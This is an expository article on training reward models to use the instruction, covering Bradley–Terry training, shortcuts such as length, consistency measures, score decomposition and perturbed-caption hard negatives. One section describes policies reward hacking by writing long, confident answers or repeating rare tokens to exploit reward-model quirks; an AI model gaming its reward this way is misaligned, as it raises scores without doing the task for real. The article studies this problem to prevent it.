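# Training reward models to tell the real instruction from altered versions of it

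## Reward models, instructions and shortcuts

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how well an output meets an instruction. It takes in the instruction and another model's output, such as a paragraph of text, a picture or a recording of a robot at work, and usually returns one number. Developers use these numbers to pick the best of several outputs and to train the policy, which is the literature's term for the model that produces the outputs. The instruction can be a question, a caption or a robot command, and a general term for it is the specification.

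A reward model's score is only useful if it depends on both the instruction and the response. A clear paragraph about tides is a bad answer to a question about taxes. But a reward model can do well on its training data while making little use of the instruction, because the better responses in that data tend to share features, such as length, that have nothing to do with any particular question. Several groups of researchers have tried to prevent this by training on contrasts between the true specification and a perturbed specification, an altered version that the same output satisfies less well or not at all. Training pushes the output's score under the true specification above its score under the perturbed one.

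### Learning from preferences

Most reward models for text are built from ordinary language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last revised in September 2026, describes the standard construction. Developers feed the language model the prompt followed by the response, then pass its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) through a small added linear layer, which outputs a single number. This number is written $r_\theta(x, y)$, where $x$ is the specification (here, the prompt), $y$ is the output (the response) and $\theta$ is the set of the model's adjustable parameters.

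People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give one answer a score, so the training data consist of comparisons. Each comparison has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. A person or a machine can make the choice. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, lists language models acting as judges, fixed rules and tools such as compilers among the automated sources, which cost less than human annotators but may be less faithful to what people want. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o and on 80,000 pairs from existing preference datasets. Combining the two sets gave better average results than using either one alone.

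To turn comparisons into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points for the chosen response gives about 0.88. The Bradley–Terry loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

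$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the average loss over all pairs. The loss for a pair is about 0.69 when the two responses score equally, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 10 points to the score of every response to one prompt would not change the loss, so a score of 5 on one question and 3 on another does not show that the first question got the better answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that anyone who needs a probability of correctness must calibrate the scores separately. The two responses in a pair also share a prompt, so the loss never directly compares one response under two prompts, which is the comparison the contrastive methods add.

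### Scalar models, pairwise models and judges

A scalar reward model gives each output its own number. A pairwise model compares two outputs for the same instruction and picks the better one. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) gives the example of PairRM, which produces a single number whose sign determines the winner. A generative judge is a language model that writes an assessment, from which developers extract a score or verdict. "Evaluator" covers all of these, along with models that score how well a picture matches a caption.

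Practice in 2026 is divided. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* still describes Bradley–Terry training as the dominant formulation, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has dropped scalar reward models, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek uses rules and test cases where a program can check the answer. For everything else, the policy also serves as a generative judge guided by rubrics, learning to assess answers while it learns to write them. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, a rubric splits the quality of a response into explicit criteria. A language model checks each criterion, and the results are combined into one number.

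Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative judge that receives the conversation so far, the new request and two candidate responses. It reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of both responses, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 to 6. Nvidia's developers chose this design because earlier work had found that generative judges generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and so lower the risk of exploitation. However, Lambert writes that generative judges tend to trail other reward models on benchmarks, and in results that Malik and colleagues published in 2025, the best scalar model averaged 84.1% against 82.1% for the best judge. Whichever design developers choose, the instruction is only part of the evaluator's input, and the design does not guarantee that the instruction affects the score.

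### Selecting outputs and training policies

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. The policy produces $N$ outputs for one specification, the reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the one with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{j \in \{1, \dots, N\}} r_\theta(x, y_j)$$

The policy's parameters do not change. In a closely related method, rejection sampling, developers then fine-tune the policy on the selected responses. Lambert describes two ways to select them, taking either the best response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses in the whole batch. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four responses to each, the batch-wide rule picks two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. That rule compares scores across prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not train a reward model to do.

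Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the policy. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This cycle runs over many batches of prompts. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the policy's starting point, so that the quantity to maximise is, on average over prompts and responses,

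$$r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy gives response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

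Best-of-N can only pick from what the policy already produces, whereas reinforcement learning can train the policy to produce outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Lambert notes that common reinforcement learning algorithms move the policy much further, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N does. A reward model error that does little harm in best-of-N selection can therefore do serious harm in reinforcement learning.

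### Shortcuts and reward hacking

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the training labels without being what the instruction asks for. Length is the standard example. Fuller answers are often better, so annotators often choose the longer of two responses. A reward model that only counted tokens would then agree with many of the labels, whatever the question was. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) also list formatting, verbosity and template-like phrases as shortcuts. They point out that a long chosen response is a problem only when the model's preference depends on its length. They test for this by stripping surface features from the chosen response and measuring how much its lead over the rejected one changes.

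Reward hacking occurs when optimisation raises the evaluator's score without a matching improvement in what the developers wanted. If a reward model scores long answers too highly, reinforcement learning will make the policy wordy. Lambert describes policies that learn to write long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, and others that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives those tokens high scores. Typically, the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines.

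Outputs can grow longer without reward hacking. During the training of Nemotron 3 Nano, responses grew quickly, but most of the growth was in the model's private reasoning, which the judge never received. Nvidia's developers concluded that this was not reward hacking. They still wanted shorter outputs, so they added a bonus for responses that were short relative to others for the same prompt, which cut verbosity by 30% without reducing accuracy. A year later, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) reported growth in both the reasoning and the final answers, which its developers limited with stronger length penalties. Such penalties address a feature that developers already know about, but they do not make the rest of the score depend on the instruction.

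### Benchmarks

Three measurements recur in research on shortcuts:

- RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, across chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning tasks.
- RM-Bench measures how often a reward model still prefers the correct response when the two responses differ in style and length.
- AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates how often a language-model judge would prefer a policy's answers to a baseline's if the two were equally long.

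RM-Bench shows how much relying on style can lower a reward model's accuracy. In its hard split, the wrong response has the more elaborate style. Liu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter reward model with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. It chose correctly in 91.3% of the easy comparisons and 41.3% of the hard ones, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

In most tasks in RewardBench 2, the harder successor to RewardBench, a reward model must pick the one right response out of four. Two of the benchmark's subsets concern instructions. In the first, the wrong responses answer a slightly different question, and in the second, they break a precise constraint such as avoiding the letter "u". The top model in the 2025 results scored 98.4% on the first and 66.3% on the second.

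Benchmark scores predict a reward model's performance better in best-of-N selection than in reinforcement learning. In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models with higher scores also gave larger best-of-N gains in code and mathematics. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 selection with 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers. Among the 17 reward models they tried in reinforcement learning, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy were built from different fine-tuned models, even if both descended from the same base model, or when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between the RewardBench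 scores of top models and the quality of the policies trained with them. Better benchmark accuracy after a change in training is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has become harder to exploit. Testing that requires optimising a policy against the reward model and judging the results by other means.

### Two running examples

The text example comes from Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, who collected pairs of similar questions with different answers. One question asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models, which describe inks and paints, and the right answer is cyan, magenta and yellow. The other asks for the three primary colours in additive colour models, which describe light from a screen, and the right answer is red, green and blue. There are four ways to pair a question with an answer, and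 two of them are right:

| | "Cyan, magenta and yellow" | "Red, green and blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Subtractive models | right | wrong |
| Additive models | wrong | right |

Both answers are short lists of three colours in the same format, so neither length nor style can separate the right pairings from the wrong ones. The evaluator has to use one word of the question and know some colour theory, so it may fail because it ignores the question or because it doesn't know the theory. In the original dataset, the first answer contains the word "subtractive", which would let an evaluator succeed by matching words, so the table lists only the colours.

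The image example is an invented one: a picture of three red apples on a blue plate, which an evaluator scores under several captions.

| Caption | Change | What the evaluator needs to mark it down |
|---|---|---|
| Three red apples on a blue plate | none | (this caption is right) |
| A dog running on a beach | unrelated | a rough idea of what is in the picture |
| Four red apples on a blue plate | count | the number of apples |
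| Three blue apples on a red plate | colours swapped | which colour belongs to which object |

The last caption contains the same words as the first, so an evaluator that only checks whether each word has a counterpart in the picture will score the two alike. The count and colour captions are near-misses, wrong pairings that differ from the right one in a single requirement. Researchers now produce such captions in bulk. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) replaces colour, number and spatial words in human-written captions, and for 15% of its pairs it substitutes the caption of another image. An altered caption is a fair test only if it is false of the picture, and automatic editing does not ensure this.

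Training on contrasts like these might make evaluators use the instruction without making them harder to exploit. An evaluator could learn to score "four red apples" lower every time and still give extra reward to any glossy, brightly lit picture. A policy trained on those rewards would soon produce glossy pictures.

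## Why ordinary preference data does not make a reward model read the instruction

An ordinary preference record contains two responses to the same instruction. Training therefore does not directly penalize a reward model for ignoring the instruction, as long as the model can predict from the responses alone which one people chose.

This argument concerns only what the data requires, and trained models may do better. In 2023, reward models were close to chance at telling similar instructions apart. Recent ones almost always score a response higher under its own instruction than under an unrelated one, but they still miss many of the instruction's finer requirements.

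### Two measures of consistency

Shen and colleagues proposed two ways to measure whether a reward model uses the instruction. Both start from two similar instructions, $x^A$ and $x^B$, and the responses that belong to them, $y^A$ and $y^B$. Response consistency is how often the model, given one instruction, scores the response that belongs to it above the other response:

$$C_{\text{res}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{D} \mathbf{1}\big[R(x^A, y^A) > R(x^A, y^B)\big]$$

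Instruction consistency keeps the response fixed and changes the instruction:

$$C_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{D} \mathbf{1}\big[R(x^A, y^A) > R(x^B, y^A)\big]$$

Here $R(x, y)$ is the reward model's score, $D$ is the set of test items, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. In the primary-colours example, response consistency requires "cyan, magenta and yellow" to score higher than "red, green and blue" under the subtractive question. Instruction consistency requires "cyan, magenta and yellow" to score higher under the subtractive question than under the additive one.

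Random guessing gives 50% on both measures. A model that ignored the instruction entirely would get 0% on instruction consistency, because its two scores would be equal and a tie counts as a failure. In practice, any change of wording moves the score a little, so a model that makes no real use of the instruction should get about 50%.

Shen and colleagues built a benchmark, Contrast Instructions, from four datasets: Stack Exchange questions, machine translation, news summaries and paraphrases of Twitter posts. They used a sentence-embedding model to turn each instruction into a vector, and kept pairs from the same dataset with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, so that the instructions would be alike without meaning the same thing. They trained reward models from the language model LLaMA-7B, using the standard Bradley–Terry loss.

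| | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaMA-7B, one model per dataset | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| LLaMA-7B, one model for all four | 53.0% | 48.8% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% |

The single-dataset models' response consistency ranged from 60.1% on paraphrases to 47.7% on summaries. The summary result is striking because the choice should not require much subtlety. In the benchmark's printed example, one article is about a woman left homeless by a storm in New York, and the other is about a couple in Devon who had almost given up hope of having a child. A model that compared the summary with the article at all should do better than chance on such items.

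The human figures are rough. They come from a majority vote of three of the study's authors on 100 randomly chosen items. Some items also have no clear answer. In the Twitter example, both posts say that EJ Manuel was the first quarterback picked in a draft, so either paraphrase would suit either post. But a gap of about 30 points is too large for these problems to explain.

Shen and colleagues expected the models to do slightly better on response consistency, since standard training compares responses and never compares instructions.

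### Splitting the score into three parts

Any score can be written as a sum of three terms:

$$R(x, y) = f(x) + g(y) + h(x, y)$$

The term $f(x)$ depends only on the instruction, while $g(y)$ depends only on the response and includes any reward for length or polish. The remainder, $h(x, y)$, depends on how well the two fit together. A reward model needs a substantial $h$ to make good use of the instruction.

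An ordinary preference record compares a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ under one instruction:

$$R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r) = \big[g(y_c) - g(y_r)\big] + \big[h(x, y_c) - h(x, y_r)\big]$$

Adding the same amount $f(x)$ to the score of every response to a prompt $x$ does not change the Bradley–Terry loss, because the two copies of $f(x)$ cancel in the difference between the two responses' scores.

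That leaves $g$ and $h$, and $g$ alone can fit the labels. If each response in the dataset appears under only one instruction, as is usual, a function of the response alone can reproduce the scores that any model gives to the training examples. A model with $h = 0$ can therefore match any other model's loss on the training data.

Such a model also has to predict people's choices in new records. It can do this either from shortcuts such as length or from the content of the response, which often reveals what the question was. For example, a reader who has not seen the question can still easily tell that "The subtractive primaries are cyan, magenta and yellow" is correct.

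Comparing one response under two instructions removes $g$ instead:

$$R(x^A, y^A) - R(x^B, y^A) = \big[f(x^A) - f(x^B)\big] + \big[h(x^A, y^A) - h(x^B, y^A)\big]$$

Both sides of the comparison have the same response, so its length and polish can no longer help the model predict the label. But now $f$ by itself can fit the labels. If people wrote all the true instructions and a program wrote all the altered ones, a model could learn to score human-written instructions higher without using the response.

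Only the crossed set, with two instructions and two responses, removes both terms. Add the scores of the two right pairings and subtract the scores of the two wrong ones:

$$\Delta = R(x^A, y^A) + R(x^B, y^B) - R(x^A, y^B) - R(x^B, y^A)$$

Each instruction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does each response. Everything in $f$ and $g$ cancels, which leaves

$$\Delta = h(x^A, y^A) + h(x^B, y^B) - h(x^A, y^B) - h(x^B, y^A)$$

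### The primary colours in numbers

Suppose a reward model has learned to favor the answer "red, green and blue" (RGB) over "cyan, magenta and yellow" (CMY), perhaps because RGB is the more familiar list. Let $g$ be 3 for RGB and 0 for CMY. Let $f$ be 2 for the subtractive question and 1 for the additive question. Let $h$ add a bonus to each correct pairing and subtract the same amount from each wrong one. The table shows the four scores as we add each term.

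| Terms in the score | Subtractive, CMY (right) | Subtractive, RGB (wrong) | Additive, CMY (wrong) | Additive, RGB (right) | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ only | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| $f + g$ | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| $f + g + h$, with a bonus of 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| $f + g + h$, with a bonus of 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 6 | 8 |

With $g$ only, RGB scores higher than CMY under both questions, which is right for one question and wrong for the other. Adding $f$ raises the scores of both answers to a question by the same amount, so RGB still scores higher under both. But each answer no longer gets the same score under both questions. CMY scores 2 under its own question and 1 under the other, while RGB scores 4 under its own question and 5 under the other.

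With a bonus of 1, both comparisons between instructions come out right. CMY scores 3 under its own question and 0 under the other, and RGB scores 5 and 4. But the wrong answer still scores higher under the subtractive question, 4 to 3, because the bonus favours the right answer by only 2 points and the model's general bias towards RGB is 3 points. All four comparisons come out right only with a bonus of 2.

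A positive $\Delta$ therefore shows that the score depends on how the instruction and response fit together, but it does not guarantee the right ranking. The ranking is right only if the part of the score that depends on this fit outweighs the model's general preference for one response.

With crossed data, the ordinary loss penalizes that preference. Suppose two training records contain the same two answers, with CMY chosen under the subtractive question and RGB chosen under the additive question. A model that ignores the question and scores RGB 2 points higher has a loss of 0.13 on the additive record and 2.13 on the subtractive record, an average of 1.13. Scoring the two answers equally would lower the average to 0.69. Because $g$ ignores the question, it cannot reduce the average any further, so any further improvement has to come from $h$.

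### What reaches the policy

A policy chooses between responses to a given prompt. Since $f(x)$ is the same for all the responses, it cannot affect which one is best. In best-of-N selection, for example, it adds the same amount to every candidate's score.

Reinforcement learning gives the same result. The policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

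Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. Adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so the policy does not change. During training, $f$ can make the updates noisier, but algorithms that compare several responses to the same prompt remove it entirely.

This limits what we can conclude from instruction consistency. If a reward model can recognise the altered instructions in a test as altered, it can reach 100% through $f$, and a policy trained on its scores will learn the same thing it would have learned without that improvement. Improving $h$ may not be enough either. In the table's third row, both comparisons between instructions are correct, but the reward is still higher for the wrong answer to the subtractive question, and a policy trained on it would learn to give that answer.

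Developers who select data across prompts have more reason to care about the prompt-level part of the score. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used each of six reward models to select the highest-scoring 30% of a pool of responses to 378 prompts. It then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt, which left every ranking within a prompt unchanged. The average human rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. The subtracted averages had carried useful information about which prompts had the better responses.

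Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained one set of models on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and another to predict the human rating of each response. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained on ratings kept responses that people had rated 0.18 points higher on average than those the Bradley–Terry models kept. Accuracy within prompts was similar, at 66.8% for the Bradley–Terry models and 68.1% for the models trained on ratings.

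### The causal version of the argument

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, put the same problem in terms of causes. They distinguish a contextual signal, meaning how much better one response meets the prompt than the other, from a context-free artefact such as a difference in length or formatting. They ask whether preference data can show that the artefact has no effect on the labels. Their argument that it sometimes cannot has four premises:

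1. The contextual signal $S$ depends on the prompt and both responses.
2. The artefact $A$ depends only on the two responses.
3. The prompt and responses affect the label only through $S$ and $A$. Leaving out random error, the probability that people choose the first response is $\sigma(\beta_s S + \beta_a A + \alpha)$, where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_a$ are the weights of the signal and the artefact and $\alpha$ is a constant.
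4. In the training data $S$ and $A$ are perfectly correlated, so $A = kS + c$ for some positive $k$ and some constant $c$.

Now suppose that the artefact really has no effect, so that $\beta_a = 0$. The expression inside $\sigma$ is then $\beta_s S + \alpha$. Because $A = kS + c$, the same quantity can be written with a weight of 1 on the artefact:

$$\beta_s S + \alpha = (\beta_s - k) S + A + (\alpha - c)$$

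The two sides assign the same probability to every label in the dataset, although only one of them uses the artefact, so no amount of data of this kind can distinguish them. For example, if $A = S$ and $\beta_s = 2$, then models that score $2S$, $S + A$ and $2A$ all fit equally well, even though the last ignores the prompt.

The algebra is sound, but perfect correlation is an extreme assumption. Liu and colleagues give a milder example in which the winning response is the longer one 80% of the time, so a model could reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. That model gets the other 20% of records wrong, so a model that also uses the prompt can reach a lower loss. When the correlation is imperfect, a model may still learn the shortcut because it is an easy partial solution, but enough data could in principle separate it from the signal.

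The proof also writes the artefact as a function of the prompt and the responses, although Liu and colleagues define it as a function of the responses alone. The argument can be repaired with their own observation that the responses in ordinary training data are always on topic for the prompt beside them. If each pair of responses appears under only one prompt, some function of the responses alone can match $S$ on every training record. That function might be more complicated than a simple artefact like length, but it would need no access to the prompt, which is the same conclusion as the one about $g$.

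In both versions of the argument, the missing evidence is the label that a pair of responses would get under a different prompt. Liu and colleagues note that a model's preference between two responses under an unrelated prompt gives an estimate of the artefact's influence, and they base their training method on this idea.

### Removing the question

If reward models rely mostly on the response, deleting the question should barely change the score. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this on reward models for mathematics in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They measured how much the score changed when they removed the question, replaced it with the question from another problem, or changed the numbers in it. They also measured the change when they left the question alone and cut steps out of the solution.

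Removing the question changed the scores least. Replacing it with another problem's question changed them more, and changing the numbers in the question changed them most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Keeping only the solution's final answer also changed the scores a lot. Xu and colleagues concluded that reward models score solutions on coherence and make little use of the question.

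Their best-of-N results can be interpreted more exactly, because all the candidates answer the same question and $f$ cancels. The table gives the average accuracy of the selected solutions on four mathematics benchmarks. An outcome model scores the whole solution, while a process model scores each step, and here only its score for the last step is used.

| Policy and reward model | No selection | Question intact | Question removed | Another problem's question |
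|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, process model 1.5B, $N = 16$ | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, process model 7B, $N = 16$ | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3.2 1B, outcome model 8B, $N = 8$ | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3.2 1B, process model 8B, $N = 8$ | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Selection keeps most of its benefit without the question. With the outcome model, it adds 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 points without it. A worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem and shows the goal, so a model can check much of the work from the solution alone.

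But these reward models are evidently sensitive to a mismatch between question and solution. A model with $h = 0$ would choose the same solution whichever question came with it, so swapping the question would not change its accuracy. Using another problem's question removed nearly all of the gain for the 7B reward model and pushed both Llama results below the accuracy without selection. The large score changes when the numbers were altered are also what a reward model that reads the question should produce, because changing the numbers in a problem usually makes a correct solution wrong.

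The study is also only indirect evidence about preference data, because its reward models learned from single solutions labelled correct or incorrect. $f$ therefore does not cancel in their loss, and a model can lower that loss just by learning which questions are easy. As in preference data, though, a solution normally appears under only one question, so training does little to make the model check the solution against the question.

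### What pretraining supplies

A language model learns to predict text from the text before it, so it must be able to relate an answer to its question. One might therefore expect a reward model built from one to use the instruction even if the preference labels do not require it.

The best recent evidence largely supports this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took responses to 519 prompts and scored each one under its own prompt and under several wrong ones. They counted how often a response scored highest under its own prompt, which is a stricter form of instruction consistency because the right prompt has to beat several rivals. The results for six reward models with seven to eight billion parameters were as follows:

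| Wrong prompts | Own prompt scored highest | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Four random prompts | 88–99% | 20% |
| The four nearest prompts by sentence embedding | 88–98% | 20% |
| Three related tasks written by a language model | 94–97% | 25% |

These figures could come from $f$ if the models simply gave some prompts higher scores. To check, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every response with the same stock reply, which thanked the user and promised to help. Against random prompts, the original prompt then came first 19% to 21% of the time, which is about chance. Against the related tasks, four of the models fell to chance, but the other two still put the original prompt first 43% and 47% of the time, so part of their apparent skill came from the wording of the prompts. In a separate statistical analysis of the scores, the match between a response and its own prompt had 4 to 18 times as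 large an effect as the identity of the response.

We cannot say exactly how much reward models have improved since 2023, because Contrast Instructions used only pairs above a set level of similarity, whereas the nearest prompt in a collection of 519 may still be quite a different request. Even so, the difference from 49.4% is large.

In the most direct test of the argument from pretraining, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small Qwen3 reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss on 6,667 ordinary preference pairs, with no swapped prompts. Across five training runs, the models with 0.6 billion parameters scored a response highest under its own prompt 87% to 92% of the time, and those with 1.7 billion did so 92% to 98% of the time. Open language models that rated responses as judges, without any reward-model training, scored 86% to 96% on a similar test. The algebra shows that many different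 reward models fit the labels equally well, but training that starts from a pretrained language model tends to find one that uses the prompt.

When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained the 0.6-billion-parameter model on the same pairs to predict 1 for each chosen response and 0 for each rejected one, it scored only 60% on the random-prompt test. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 95% with the same method. Four of the six released models also lost much of their sensitivity to the prompt when the input lacked the marker that normally ends a response. In one of them, the average penalty for a wrong prompt fell from 3.25 standard deviations to 0.28. A developer who left out the marker in deployment could have a reward model that barely used the instruction despite an excellent test result.

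Shortcuts can also appear without any support from the labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on a public preference dataset in which the researchers randomly swapped some of the chosen and rejected responses. At a swap rate of 50%, the labels were pure noise and accuracy fell to chance, but the scores still ordered responses by length. Length is part of $g$, and a model can have a strong $h$ and a harmful $g$ at the same time.

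The models struggle more with fine distinctions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested wrong prompts that asked only part of the original question. The six models scored the response highest under its own prompt 69% to 79% of the time, and the average penalty for the wrong prompt fell to between a quarter and just over half of the penalty for a random one. Some of this drop may be reasonable, since a full answer to a question usually answers its parts. That explanation does not apply to the RewardBench 2 subset about precise constraints, where a response either obeys the constraint or breaks it. The same six models scored between 30% and 49% on that subset, where guessing would score 25%.

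*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) measured finer distinctions with a crossed design. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles and then four prompts, each calling for one of those styles. In one example, a terse, formal response fits a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and a casual, wordy one fits a request to explain the term at a safety workshop for teenagers. Every response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three. A model that scored responses without using the prompt would therefore get exactly 50% of the pairwise comparisons right and pick the best of the four responses 25% of the time.

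The best results among 24 reward models were 70.0% on pairs and 49.3% on picking the best of four. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did best on pairs, and in the test with random prompts it had scored responses highest under their own prompt 99% of the time. Both results would make sense if its $h$ is large when the topic of the prompt changes and small when only the required style does, so that a general preference for one kind of response often decides the ranking. Zhou and Li report no human score on the benchmark, and since language models wrote the prompts, some of the intended matches may be debatable. But a model that picks the wrong response about half the time provides a poor training signal for a policy that has to follow such requests.

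Ordinary preference data contains few comparisons that would teach a reward model to tell an instruction from an altered version of it. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* makes the general point that the choice of comparisons determines what a reward model learns. To teach a reward model that "four red apples" is the wrong caption for a picture of three, developers have to supply comparisons in which only the number changes.

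## What makes a perturbed instruction a fair negative

A negative is a pairing of instruction and output that training treats as wrong, and a hard negative is one that closely resembles a right pairing. Changing the number in a caption, for example, can produce a hard negative with one edit. The negative is fair only if the output fails the altered instruction and the intended fact is the only clue to the label. Training must also keep the score the same when a rewording preserves the meaning, or the evaluator may learn to penalize every change.

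Most of the evidence comes from work on image captions, where researchers have repeatedly built sets of hard negatives and then found ways to solve them without using the images.

### Kinds of alteration

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts altered captions by whether they replace, swap or add an element. The table includes several of its captions, along with other common alterations.

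| Alteration | True instruction | Altered instruction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated instruction | Name the primary colours in subtractive models | Explain how to renew a passport | The topic alone reveals the mismatch |
| Similar instruction from the same dataset | Name the primary colours in subtractive models | Name the primary colours in additive models | One answer may suit both |
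| Replaced word | A man sitting in front of a laptop | A man standing in front of a laptop | The new word may also be true |
| Swapped attributes | A girl in white facing a man in black | A girl in black facing a man in white | The result may be absurd |
| Changed count | Three red apples on a blue plate | Four red apples on a blue plate | "Three" may mean "at least three" |
| Added requirement | A teddy bear and a stuffed fish | A teddy bear, a stuffed fish and a robot toy | The extra length gives the label away |
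| Negated requirement | A red fire hydrant on a sidewalk | No red fire hydrant on a sidewalk | The word "no" gives the label away |

A replaced word tests whether the evaluator can recognise that something is missing from the picture. A swap keeps every word and changes only how the words fit together. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained on both kinds in *Removing Distributional Discrepancies in Captions Improves Image-Text Alignment*. They cite earlier findings that randomly mismatched captions are not enough to teach a model how a caption's structure relates to the picture. But a slightly altered caption often happens to be true of the picture, while a random one rarely is.

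### Altering the instruction, the output or both

A developer can keep the picture of three red apples and change "three" to "four" in the caption. The picture's general appeal, $g$, then cancels, but the caption's plausibility, $f$, does not. Most datasets use this design because text is easy to edit.

The developer could instead keep the caption and add a fourth apple to the picture. This cancels $f$ and leaves $g$, so the evaluator can identify the wrong picture from traces of editing. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 image–text benchmarks and found that generated negatives are easy to tell from real photographs. One advantage of altering the output is that it trains the evaluator to compare different outputs for the same instruction, which it must do when it scores a policy.

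A design that takes more work starts with both captions and has an image generator produce a picture from each. This gives all four pairings, so both $f$ and $g$ cancel. But generators do not always follow their prompts, so a picture generated from "four red apples" needs checking before it can serve as a right answer to that caption. Li and colleagues built test sets for attributes, counts and positions by generating 50 images from each prompt, then picking by hand one that matched it and one that did not.

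### When the output still satisfies the altered instruction

A false negative is a pairing labelled wrong although the output does satisfy the altered instruction. Let $S(x)$ be the set of outputs that satisfy instruction $x$, and let $y$ be an output in that set. The altered instruction $x'$ gives a fair negative only if $y$ is not in $S(x')$. Whether this holds depends on how the two sets overlap:

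| Relation between the instructions | Example | Is the altered instruction a fair negative? |
|---|---|---|
| The true one implies the altered one | "exactly two apples" → "at least two apples"; "a poodle" → "a dog" | Never |
| The altered one implies the true one | "at least two apples" → "exactly two apples"; "a dog" → "a poodle" | Only if the picture has more than two apples, or the dog is another breed |
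| Neither implies the other, but both can be true | "a white dog" → "a furry dog" | Only if the dog is not furry |
| Both cannot be true | "exactly three apples" → "exactly four apples" | Always |

An unqualified "two apples" is harder to classify. People usually mean exactly two, but a picture of three apples also contains two. Developers must choose one reading before they label the pair, and a policy trained on the resulting scores will learn that reading.

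Dropping a requirement always produces an instruction that the true one implies. *CREPE* (Ma, Hong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a plant in a yellow vase on top of a black television. "A black television" is still true of that picture, although it leaves out the plant and the vase. Similarly, a 40-word summary that satisfies "summarise this in under 50 words" also satisfies "summarise this". A fuller summary might be better without the limit, but removing the limit does not make the short one wrong. If developers use such pairs at all, it is usually safer to label them as ties.

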